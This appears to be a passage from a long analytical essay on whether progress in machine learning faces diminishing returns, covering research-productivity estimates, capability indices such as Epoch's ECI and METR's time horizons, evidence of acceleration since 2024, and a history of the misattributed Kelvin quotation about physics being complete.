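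The ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. With λ set to 1, the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply returns of about 5 for computer chips and 0.3 for the American economy. Erdil and colleagues estimated returns for four kinds of software, using the number of published authors to measure effort.

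| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Returns to research | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Logic solvers | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

The last two rows cover older branches of computing. Logic solvers check whether a set of conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, that meets a set of constraints.

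The ranges are wide because each estimate is based on a single long-run doubling time. The method also assumes that β is positive, so it can estimate how steeply returns fall in these fields but can't test whether they fall.

Computer chess offers a better test because volunteers have logged years of work on Stockfish, a free chess program. From these records, Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength and a daily count of the experiments behind it. They estimated β at 0.48, with a small margin of error, so each doubling of Stockfish's efficiency made further progress about 28% slower for the same amount of testing. They estimated returns to research at 0.83.

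The simplest way to estimate returns is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of effort. For the chess engine Stockfish, this gives 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate, because the shortcut works only when both have grown steadily for a long time. The more careful method also has limits. When Erdil and colleagues applied it to Bloom's figures for the American economy, they couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on growth. The number of researchers and productivity had risen so closely together that, for separating λ from β, 67 years of data provided about as much information as three independent observations.

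### Five doublings of computing power for one of output

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), Michael Douglas and Sergiy Verstyuk tried to measure progress across the whole field. They built an index from 8,858 task-dataset pairs, much as a stock exchange builds an index from share prices.

The index rises whenever someone sets a record. Suppose that one day a model raises the best score on an image test from 80% to 84%, a 5% improvement, and another raises the best score on a text test from 50% to 55%, a 10% improvement. Tests with more results get more weight, so if the image test has 30 results and the text test has 10, the average improvement is 6.25%. Douglas and Verstyuk multiply this by the number of records set that day, here two, and divide by the number of tests introduced in the past year. If that number is 500, the index rises by 0.025%. They compound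 these daily changes and take the logarithm of the result.

A benchmark's influence on the index depends partly on whether its creators chose to report accuracy or error. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% counts as a 5.6% improvement, but the same result reported as a fall in error from 10% to 5% counts as a 50% improvement. The same problem arose in the dispute over whether to measure gains in bushels or percentages.

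Douglas and Verstyuk compared the index with older measures of output. Over about five decades, the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents doubled roughly every ten years, while computing power doubled about every two. They explain this 5:1 ratio with a standard economic formula:

output = A × (computing power)^0.2 × (researchers)^0.8

A now stands for everything else that affects productivity. The exponents come from American research companies, which spent about 80% of their value added on employee pay in 2017. In a competitive market, that share should match labour's contribution. Doubling computing power then raises output by only 15%, so doubling output takes five doublings of computing power, or ten years.

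The explanation is incomplete. It gives a ten-year doubling time only if the number of researchers barely grows. If the workforce grew by 3% a year, the doubling time would fall to about seven and a half years. The formula also has no term for ideas getting harder to find, so doubling both researchers and computing power doubles output, however much the field has already discovered. That may be reasonable if output is measured in papers, because researchers can keep writing them at the same rate even as the discoveries get smaller.

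The index and other measures of benchmark performance doubled every 2.5 to 3 years instead of following the ten-year pattern, and patents have grown about as fast since 2012. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that they underestimated the computing power going into AI, because they assumed AI used a constant share of all American computing. Nvidia's revenue alone rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Compute for the most notable models doubled about every six months over those years. Five such doublings take two and a half years, which is close to the doubling time they found for benchmarks.

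That match is less convincing because the 0.2 does not come from AI laboratories. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up only about a third of the cost of developing a leading model. If computing power accounts for most of the rest, its exponent is closer to two-thirds, and one and a half doublings of computing power would double output.

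Combining thousands of tests at least avoids relying on one where scores are already near the maximum. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) sees a sign of diminishing returns in MMLU, where yearly gains shrank from 16.1 points to 3.6 while spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year. MMLU scores were near the maximum by then, so the gains had to shrink however much anyone spent.

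### After agents joined the research

AI agents have taken on a growing share of machine learning research since 2025, but they aren't counted as authors. Studies that measure research effort by counting authors therefore can't simply be extended to the present. The burden of knowledge may also matter less, since a language model doesn't need ten years of education before it can read the latest papers.

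The formula that Douglas and Verstyuk used would change even more. Agents run on computing power, so buying chips now adds researchers as well as equipment. If agents could fully replace people, output would grow in proportion to computing power, and the 5:1 ratio would become 1:1.

Falling returns within a field should carry over better to research done by AI agents. If the easy ways of making a model more efficient have already been found, agents will have only the harder ones left too. But λ, the exponent for duplicated work, could change a great deal, because a thousand copies of one model may all try the same idea. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the usual equations leave out a limit on how much research effort anyone can use at once.

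Recent studies again estimate returns by dividing one growth rate by another. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that AI models become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while staff numbers at leading laboratories grow about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07 (95% range 0.45 to 2.52). For language models specifically, Tadepalli cites an estimate of 1.89 by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

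Tadepalli's figures imply that if efficiency has improved at a steady rate while staff more than doubled every year, research productivity in machine learning has halved about every ten months, compared with every ten years for chips in Bloom's figures. But efficiency itself more than doubles each year. With each doubling of efficiency, research productivity falls by about half, compared with 13% for each doubling of transistor density. On this measure, returns fall more steeply in machine learning than in chips, but much less steeply than in the American economy as a whole, where each doubling would cut research productivity by nine-tenths.

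This calculation has the weakness that chess exposed, and its inputs are disputed. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly efficiency gains that range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. If research effort triples every year, these imply returns of 0.4 and 2.1. Effort is uncertain too, because the laboratories don't publish how much computing power their research agents use. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that all the existing estimates come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, which makes it hard to tell how much of the progress researchers would have made without that growth.

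It is unclear whether agents have already offset the falling returns. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no appreciable acceleration in published algorithmic improvements by August 2026. This puzzled METR's researchers, because in January a team led by Yuksekgonul had used a language model to beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried, at trivial cost. In July, METR (2026) estimated that for one task, speeding up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, agents were better value than people only on budgets below about $3,000. Neither of METR's results covers work that laboratories keep private.

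Cunningham and colleagues calculated that progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips only if agents made AI research at least 15% more productive with each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. From engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, they estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it is rising.

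## The case that machine learning has sped up since 2024

Models appear to have improved faster since 2024 on two scales, the Epoch AI index used in that calculation and METR's time horizon. Both measure progress per year and don't account for the effort behind it.

### One scale from many tests

Because scores flatten near a benchmark's maximum, as they did on MMLU, no single test covers the whole period. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It relies on a logistic formula:

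probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time. The chance rises to 73% for a model one unit above the difficulty and 88% for a model two units above, and falls to 12% for a model two units below.

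In the essay mentioned earlier, Gregory Lewis suspects that the indices share an artefact. He explains in *General capability* (2026) that Epoch AI treats each benchmark as a single question and uses the model's score in place of the probability. Software then finds the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce the known scores.

This lets Epoch AI compare models that no single benchmark could compare. Suppose the oldest model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scores 88%, which puts them two units apart. On a hard benchmark, the newer model scores 12% and the newest scores 50%, which is also a gap of two units. The newest model is then four units above the oldest, even if the oldest would score zero on the hard benchmark.

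The units of Epoch AI's scale are arbitrary. Epoch set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, which doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026.

### Tasks measured in human hours

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, rather than by models' results. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed people with the right expertise on a range of software and reasoning tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. They chose length because AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than carrying out any single step.

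The formula is almost the same, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log h − log t)))

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.5 each time the task length doubles, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 73% of fifteen-minute tasks and 27% of four-hour tasks. A model with a five-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person five hours, and it will fail about half of such tasks.

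### A change of pace in 2024

Using models released by December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. It estimated that growth accelerated by 90% starting in April 2024. Growth in the time horizon accelerated less, by 40% starting in October 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) similarly estimated that the horizon doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, or grew about 3.3-fold, 3.9-fold and 6.5-fold a year.

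The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Laboratories train these models heavily with reinforcement learning. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, a few months before press reports that progress had stalled. Epoch AI calculates that the best reasoning models have since gained 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster only in 2026, so that can't explain a change in 2024.

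### Eight curves and four measures

You can almost always find a break in a short, noisy series if you look for one. So in April 2026, Epoch AI asked which of eight curves best predicted results it had not yet seen.

| Curve | Score at time t | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and other models | changes once, with a possible jump |
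| Line with an optional bend | slope may change at one date | changes at most once |
| Logarithmic acceleration | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | rises exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI fitted these curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems that models solve by writing code. It first fitted each curve to only the early results, which for the ECI were those up to June 2024, and used the curve to predict the later ones. It then added one observation at a time, repeating the fit and the predictions, and judged the curves mainly by their errors over the following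 six months.

Because more frequent releases can look like faster progress, the researchers also prepared the data in four different ways. One used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another filled in a value for every day between records. The researchers also dropped observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed. The main conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

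The reasoning split predicted best on the three measures that showed acceleration. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On any one of these measures, though, several of the other accelerating curves did nearly as well. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but weak evidence about whether it is still speeding up. Two straight lines imply that the new pace will continue, whereas a hyperbola implies that the pace will soon increase without limit.

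WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line best predicted its results. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions. The series also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change in the trend would be hard to detect.

### Running out of long tasks

METR's time horizon estimates became less precise as models improved, because most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. In January 2026, METR switched to a new set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. Within weeks, the best models could complete nearly all of the new tasks.

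Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, described the problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January she had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for Opus 4.5, released only two and a half months earlier. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, the two ends of that range are more than a year of progress apart. The suite contained few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had guessed the human time instead of measuring it.

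On 20 November 2026 METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier time horizon plot and says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

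Imprecise horizons don't necessarily make the trend imprecise. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the growth rate.

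The published acceleration could still be too low if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. They would have finished sooner than typical experts, so their times would make those tasks look too short and recent models' horizons too low. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

### Where a computer can check the answer

Laboratories have targeted mathematics and programming, which dominate the three measures that accelerated. Reinforcement learning suits both because a program can check and reward thousands of answers. A good choice of research direction is much harder to reward because its value may not be clear for months. The poor results on METR's judgment tasks are what one would expect if the speed-up were partly confined to work that a program can check.

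Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares the horizons implied by models' ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how the same models performed on the companies' own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as the one Google observed.

Naam also found that the gap was growing. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly than benchmark extrapolations predicted. A constant gap would not have weakened the claim of acceleration, because models could have been improving just as quickly from a lower starting point. Four months is a short period, and employees may hand over messier jobs as agents improve, which would slow the horizon's measured growth. Even so, these results are the most direct challenge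 to any claim that *all* useful abilities sped up together.

The restriction to checkable tasks matters less for machine learning research than it would for law, because much of the daily work is writing code and running experiments with numerical results. Faster progress on such tasks could speed up the field considerably, even if people still had to decide which experiments were worth running.

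### Whether every point is worth the same

Lewis objects to the scales. A higher score probably does mean a better model, but ten points at the top may not represent the same gain in ability as ten points lower down. Faster-rising scores therefore don't establish that progress has accelerated.

Lewis illustrates the problem with time horizons. By METR's estimates, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719. If minutes measured ability directly, that update would have been a greater advance than all previous progress in computing. He thinks the logarithm of the horizon is a more sensible measure, since human completion times tend to grow exponentially as tasks get harder. On that scale the update was worth 1.3 doublings, which is large but plausible. Epoch AI used the logarithm in its study, so its finding doesn't depend on treating minutes as a direct measure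 of ability.

Equal increases on a logarithmic scale are not equally difficult for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time people take. For AI, a task that took people 30 minutes was hardly more difficult than one that took them two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This probably strengthens the case for acceleration. The doubling times above, applied backwards from Opus 4.5, imply that the best models passed a 30-minute horizon during 2024, so their horizons have since grown faster even though further increases were more difficult.

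More specifically, Lewis suspects that a change in the tests distorted both scales at about the same time. From 2024 onwards, researchers introduced many benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and these have on average about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. METR's suite also combines very short software actions with longer tasks, and its trend steepens roughly where models finish the short ones.

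Longer tasks separate models more sharply because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 100 steps in a row only 13% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete them 37% of the time. Steady improvement on single steps could therefore look like sudden acceleration once the tests became longer.

In principle, the ECI's logistic formula corrects for discrimination, but only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, which Lewis doubts. METR's version uses one slope for both short and long tasks. WeirdML, a single benchmark with fairly low discrimination, showed no break, as Lewis's theory predicts. He calls the evidence far from conclusive, and the arrival of reasoning models would also explain the pattern.

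### One speed-up at each laboratory

In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

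To many readers this looked like a second acceleration after the one in 2024. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024, nostalgebraist disputed that, arguing that if the leading edge of the field had doubled its pace twice, it would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. On this account, OpenAI sped up once in 2024 and overtook its rivals, so its trend became the industry's. Anthropic sped up once in late 2025 and then caught up. Anthropic's later adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning might explain the second acceleration, without agents having accelerated the research.

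Epoch AI's published scores broadly support the separate dates. OpenAI's best score rose by less than three points in the fourteen months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then by about 16 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and then by about 22 a year until Fable 5 in June 2026. The last figure is uncertain, because the error range on Fable 5's score alone means it could be anywhere from 18 to 27.

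The same numbers are evidence against one version of Lewis's objection, that points became easier to earn above about 135. If that were true, every laboratory's models should have started improving faster on reaching that level, but Anthropic's climbed from 134 to 147 at nearly their old pace and sped up only afterwards. Lewis's broader objection could still be right, because the newer tests could have favoured the skills that OpenAI trained first.

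Before nostalgebraist's comment, Mowshowitz had considered another alternative to continuing acceleration, a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. Data from public models alone could fit that explanation. When he added unreleased models, the data no longer fitted a jump with no change in pace afterwards, and the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also matched it well.

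None of this refutes nostalgebraist, who accepts that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled and disputes only the cause. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, more than six months before its trend steepened. Nostalgebraist's explanation therefore holds only if Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning much later than it adopted it, which is plausible but can't be checked from public scores. If agents are driving the acceleration, Anthropic's pace should keep rising as the agents improve, whereas after a late but ordinary change in training it should stay steady at the new rate.

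### Twice the progress with three times the staff

On tasks whose results a computer can check, these findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that progress in machine learning has slowed. They don't show that ideas have become easier to find, because research effort grew too.

The rate of progress on the ECI rose about 2.3-fold, from 6 points a year to 14, between two periods whose midpoints are about 1.4 years apart. If staff at leading laboratories grew 2.4-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimated, their number rose about 3.4-fold over that interval. By this rough calculation, progress per researcher would have fallen by about a third. It would have risen only if staff had grown more slowly than about 1.8-fold a year.

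That calculation takes ECI points at face value, so Lewis's objection also applies to it. It also leaves out computing power and the work of agents. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user reads OpenAI's published charts as showing that its researchers' use of AI tokens has risen by about 900% since July 2026, while experiments per researcher have barely increased. Tokens have become cheaper, so effort did not rise tenfold. But counting the agents' work along with staff would show a steeper fall in research productivity than counting staff alone.

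## Claims that physics was complete, and what Kelvin actually said

A field can advance quickly and still be close to its end, so rising scores can't settle whether machine learning is nearly finished. People who doubt that any science is nearly finished often cite a remark attributed to Lord Kelvin, the British physicist William Thomson (1824–1907), who helped found the science of heat. No one has shown that he said it. The remark is that "there is nothing new to be discovered in physics now" and that only more precise measurement remains. It serves as a cautionary tale because physicists had relativity and the beginnings of quantum theory within a few years of when he supposedly said it.

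### A quotation without a source

According to OpenMind's *Lord Kelvin and the End of Physics, Which He Never Predicted* (2019), the remark is usually placed in a 1900 address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Other dates circulate, including 1897 and 1892. Montambaux's *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* (2026) suggests that 1892 comes from confusion with the year Thomson became Lord Kelvin.

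The physicist Steven Weinberg could not find the remark in Kelvin's collected speeches. Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes on Discovery* reports that Walter Isaacson found no direct evidence that Kelvin said it while writing his biography of Einstein. The website's editor also searched for a printed source and found none, and noted that the remark is missing from the main two-volume biography of Kelvin. *Kelvin's clouds* (Passon, 2021) concludes that it appears nowhere in Kelvin's writings.

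Kelvin could have said in private that physics was complete, but a public address by someone so famous should have left some trace in print. His known speeches also suggest the opposite view, that precise measurement was a way of finding new things. In 1871, he told the British Association that nearly all the grandest discoveries had been rewards for accurate measurement and patient work on the numbers.

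### Michelson and the sixth decimal place

The quotation attributed to Kelvin most likely comes from a speech by Albert Michelson, who later became the first American to win the Nobel prize in physics. He gave the speech, *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, in July 1894 to mark the opening of the University of Chicago's new physics laboratory. Michelson began by cautioning that it is "never safe to affirm" that physics has no more marvels in store. He then said that physicists had probably established most of the grand underlying principles, and that further advances would come mainly from applying them rigorously. He added that an unnamed "eminent physicist" had remarked that future truths were "to be looked for in the sixth place of decimals", meaning in measurements accurate to about one part in a million.

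Michelson had built his career on precise measurement and was opening a laboratory, so he had reason to argue for its importance. He put the case more strongly in *Light Waves and Their Uses* (1903), based on his 1899 lectures. He wrote that the more important fundamental laws had all been discovered, and that the possibility of new discoveries ever supplanting them was "exceedingly remote". Yet in the same passage he argued that most future discoveries would come from small exceptions to those laws. Astronomers had found Neptune because Uranus strayed slightly from its predicted path, and Lord Rayleigh had found argon because of tiny discrepancies in the weight of nitrogen.

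Robert Millikan, a physicist who attended the opening and later worked under Michelson, wrote in *Biographical Memoir of Albert Abraham Michelson* (1938) that he thought the eminent physicist Michelson had quoted was Kelvin. He added that Michelson later reproached himself "unmercifully" for repeating the words. Millikan was recalling the speech after 44 years and offered Kelvin's name only as a guess.

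Montambaux doubts that Michelson meant Kelvin and wonders whether he meant James Clerk Maxwell. In a lecture at Cambridge in 1871, Maxwell mentioned a widespread opinion that physicists would soon have nothing to do but measure the constants of nature to another decimal place. But he rejected it, arguing that careful measurement had repeatedly opened up new fields of research. If Michelson meant Maxwell, he credited him with an opinion that Maxwell had argued against.

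Millikan's guess may have helped attach the idea to Kelvin. A friend told Weinberg that people at Cambridge in the late 1940s widely quoted Kelvin as saying physics was finished. In May 2000, Larry Smith asked a mailing list for physics teachers where the quotation came from, having found it only on a web page with no source. Rauber (2000), in *Re: Kelvin quote*, reproduced an answer that suggested Michelson instead but presented words from the 1903 book as part of the 1894 speech. Despite corrections, Kelvin still gets the credit in a physics paper, *The conception of photons* (2017), and in a copy of a page from Wikipedia's Scotland portal, *Portal:Scotland/Selected quotes/33*.

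### Jolly's advice to Planck

There is better evidence that Philipp von Jolly, a professor in Munich, thought physics was nearly complete. Max Planck, whose work later started quantum theory, asked him in about 1874 about the subject's prospects. Planck described the reply fifty years later in a lecture that Montambaux quotes at length. Jolly called physics an almost fully mature science, which had been crowned by the law of conservation of energy and would soon take its final form. He said there might be "a speck or a bubble" left to examine in some corner, but theoretical physics was approaching the completeness that geometry had possessed for centuries.

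People often retell this as advice to stay out of physics. In Planck's account, Jolly only describes the state of the field, though a student could easily have taken the description as discouragement. Planck was also recalling a conversation from half a century earlier, after his own work had proved Jolly wrong, and people tend to embellish such stories over time. Even so, his account is first-hand, and nobody has produced a first-hand account of the remark attributed to Kelvin.

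### The two clouds

Kelvin gave a lecture at the Royal Institution in London on 27 April 1900 and published an enlarged version as *Nineteenth century clouds over the dynamical theory of heat and light* (Kelvin, 1901). It opens by describing two clouds that obscured the theory that heat and light are forms of motion.

His first cloud concerned the ether, a substance that physicists thought carried light waves as air carries sound. To transmit light's sideways vibrations, the ether had to behave like an elastic solid. Kelvin asked how the Earth could move through such a solid at 30 kilometres a second. He suggested that atoms and ether might occupy the same space, so the Earth would not have to push the ether aside. But then the ether should stream through every laboratory, and Michelson and Edward Morley had looked for that motion in 1887 without finding it.

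Kelvin saw no flaw in their experiment. He mentioned one possible explanation for its result, a proposal by George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz that moving objects shrink slightly, in this case by about one part in a hundred million. He still regarded the cloud as "very dense".

The second cloud was a theorem by Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann, now called equipartition. It implies that heat energy divides equally among all the independent ways in which a molecule can hold it. If there are f of these, the heat needed to warm a standard quantity of gas (one mole) by one degree at constant volume should be:

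heat capacity = f × R/2

R is the same constant for every gas. An argon atom can move in three directions, so f is 3, and measurements agreed. A molecule made of two atoms can also rotate in two ways, and its vibration counts twice, once for the motion of the atoms and once for the stretching of the bond between them. So f should be 7, but experiments gave about 5. Bigger molecules have more ways to vibrate, so their heat capacities should have been much higher, but the measured values were hardly higher at all.

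Kelvin devoted 45 of the paper's 56 numbered paragraphs to this problem. His assistant, William Anderson, drew random speeds from shuffled packs of numbered cards and worked out more than five thousand collisions by hand. In one series of 300 collisions, two average energies that should have been equal differed by a factor of 2.4. Kelvin ended by proposing that the simplest solution was to deny the theorem's conclusion.

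Montambaux calls the lecture visionary, and Kelvin did pick out two problems that relativity and quantum theory later solved, but he did not foresee the solutions. He kept the old mechanics and blamed the theorem, but it was the mechanics that had to change. In 1907, Einstein took a first step toward the answer by assuming that vibrations absorb energy only in fixed amounts, or quanta. At ordinary temperatures, most collisions between two-atom molecules can't supply even one quantum of vibrational energy, so the vibration absorbs almost no heat and f is 5 instead of 7.

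Passon found thirteen accounts of the lecture in textbooks and popular science books, and every one contained some inaccuracy. Twelve named black-body radiation, the light given off by a hot, perfectly absorbing object, as one of the clouds. Kelvin never mentioned it. Rayleigh did not apply equipartition to such radiation until that June, and Planck found the correct formula in October. Louis de Broglie had already confused this problem with Kelvin's in his 1924 thesis.

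Many authors also call the clouds "small", a word Kelvin didn't use. *Lambda, the Fifth Foundational Constant Considered by Einstein* (2018) contains both errors. Passon thinks these versions persist because a complacent Kelvin makes the revolution that followed seem more dramatic. Even if Kelvin had been complacent, his view would be weak evidence of what other physicists thought, because he was 75 and many of them saw him as the last prominent defender of a purely mechanical view of nature.

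### Why the foundations looked secure

Physicists in the early 1890s had good reasons for confidence. Newton's laws accounted for the motions of the planets, apart from a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Maxwell's theory explained light as an electromagnetic wave, and thermodynamics connected heat with other forms of energy. Carroll (2024) writes that physicists could have been forgiven for hoping they were on track to understand everything. Peebles, in *Nineteenth and Twentieth Century Clouds Over the Twenty-First Century Virtual Observatory*, adds that the growing power and communications industries depended on these laws. Kelvin had made his fortune from the transatlantic telegraph cable.

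Wilhelm Röntgen announced his unexpected discovery of X-rays in early 1896, about eighteen months after Michelson's speech. Within months Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity. Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy then argued that radioactive atoms were turning from one element into another, although chemists had long believed that elements never change. Individual atoms seemed to decay at random, so an old radium atom was no more likely to decay in the next hour than a new one.

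Radioactivity also released a great deal of energy from no obvious source. *A Sense of Crisis* (Kragh, 2012) describes how a few physicists were desperate enough to consider giving up conservation of energy, the law that Jolly had regarded as the crown of physics. That law survived, but Newton's mechanics was no longer the fundamental account of motion. Einstein's 1905 theory of relativity made measurements of time and length depend on the observer's motion and removed the need for an ether. Quantum theory replaced the old mechanics inside atoms and molecules.

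### How many people believed it

Historians disagree with the popular picture of physicists as complacent. Kragh estimates that the world had only 1,200 to 1,500 academic physicists at the time. Some thought their science was essentially complete, but he says this was "hardly the generally held view". Lawrence Badash, who surveyed opinion across a wider academic community in 1972, described the belief as a "low-grade infection", but a very real one. Peebles accepts that description but thinks the belief had little effect on the research of leading physicists.

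Those physicists' writings support him. In 1899 Henry Rowland, the president of the American Physical Society, told its members that they still had to find out what matter, gravitation, electricity and the ether were. Even Michelson, in the book where he declared that the important laws had been discovered, admitted that the theory of the ether was unsatisfactory.

Weinberg thought complacency was more widespread. One of his examples came from Millikan, who was a graduate student in New York in 1894. Millikan's flatmates teased him constantly for sticking to a "finished" and "dead" subject when the social sciences were just opening up. But one of the flatmates was studying medicine and the other three sociology and political science, so the story is better evidence of what outsiders thought than of what physicists thought.

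Some physicists who wanted to replace the old foundations also thought physics was nearly complete. Around 1900, a group of mostly younger theorists expected to overturn Newtonian mechanics by deriving all of mechanics from electromagnetism. According to Kragh, they also felt, in a sense, that they were approaching the end of fundamental physics. Relativity and quantum theory soon overtook their programme as well.

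Astronomy may have come closer than physics to the popular picture of a science that thought itself nearly complete. The astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote that "we do appear to be fast approaching the limits of our knowledge", and complained that one comet was much like another. His colleagues spent much of their time cataloguing the positions and brightness of hundreds of thousands of stars. As Peebles recounts, that dreary work helped establish the scale of our galaxy, and by 1927 the study of distances beyond it had led to the theory of an expanding universe.

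### Known laws and remaining discoveries

Someone can believe that the basic principles of physics or machine learning are known without believing that nothing is left to discover. Argon, for example, was a new element whose discovery broke no law of physics. The nineteenth-century statements read quite differently when we separate these two beliefs.

| Speaker | Were the fundamental laws known? | Were discoveries still to come? |
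|---|---|---|
| Maxwell, 1871 | Made no such claim | Yes, including whole new fields |
| Jolly, about 1874, as Planck recalled | Very nearly | Only minor ones |
| Michelson, 1894 | Probably most of them | Yes, perhaps astonishing ones |
| Rowland, 1899 | No | Yes |
| Kelvin, 1900 | The theory of heat and light had two serious problems | Did not discuss it |
| Michelson, 1903 | Yes, the more important ones | Yes, through exceptions to the laws |
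| The quotation credited to Kelvin | Not mentioned | No |

The only flat denial that physics had anything left to discover is the sentence Kelvin apparently never said. Jolly came closest to making that claim, and we know his words from Planck's recollection.

Michelson's prediction was partly right. Planck found his radiation formula after more precise measurements in Berlin had exposed errors in the previous one. Michelson's search for the ether depended on detecting differences of about one part in a hundred million, two decimal places beyond the sixth. Relativity later explained why he found nothing, although Passon notes that the experiment played no essential role in how Einstein reached the theory. But X-rays and radioactivity were new phenomena that no one had been looking for, and their discovery owed little to more precise measurement.

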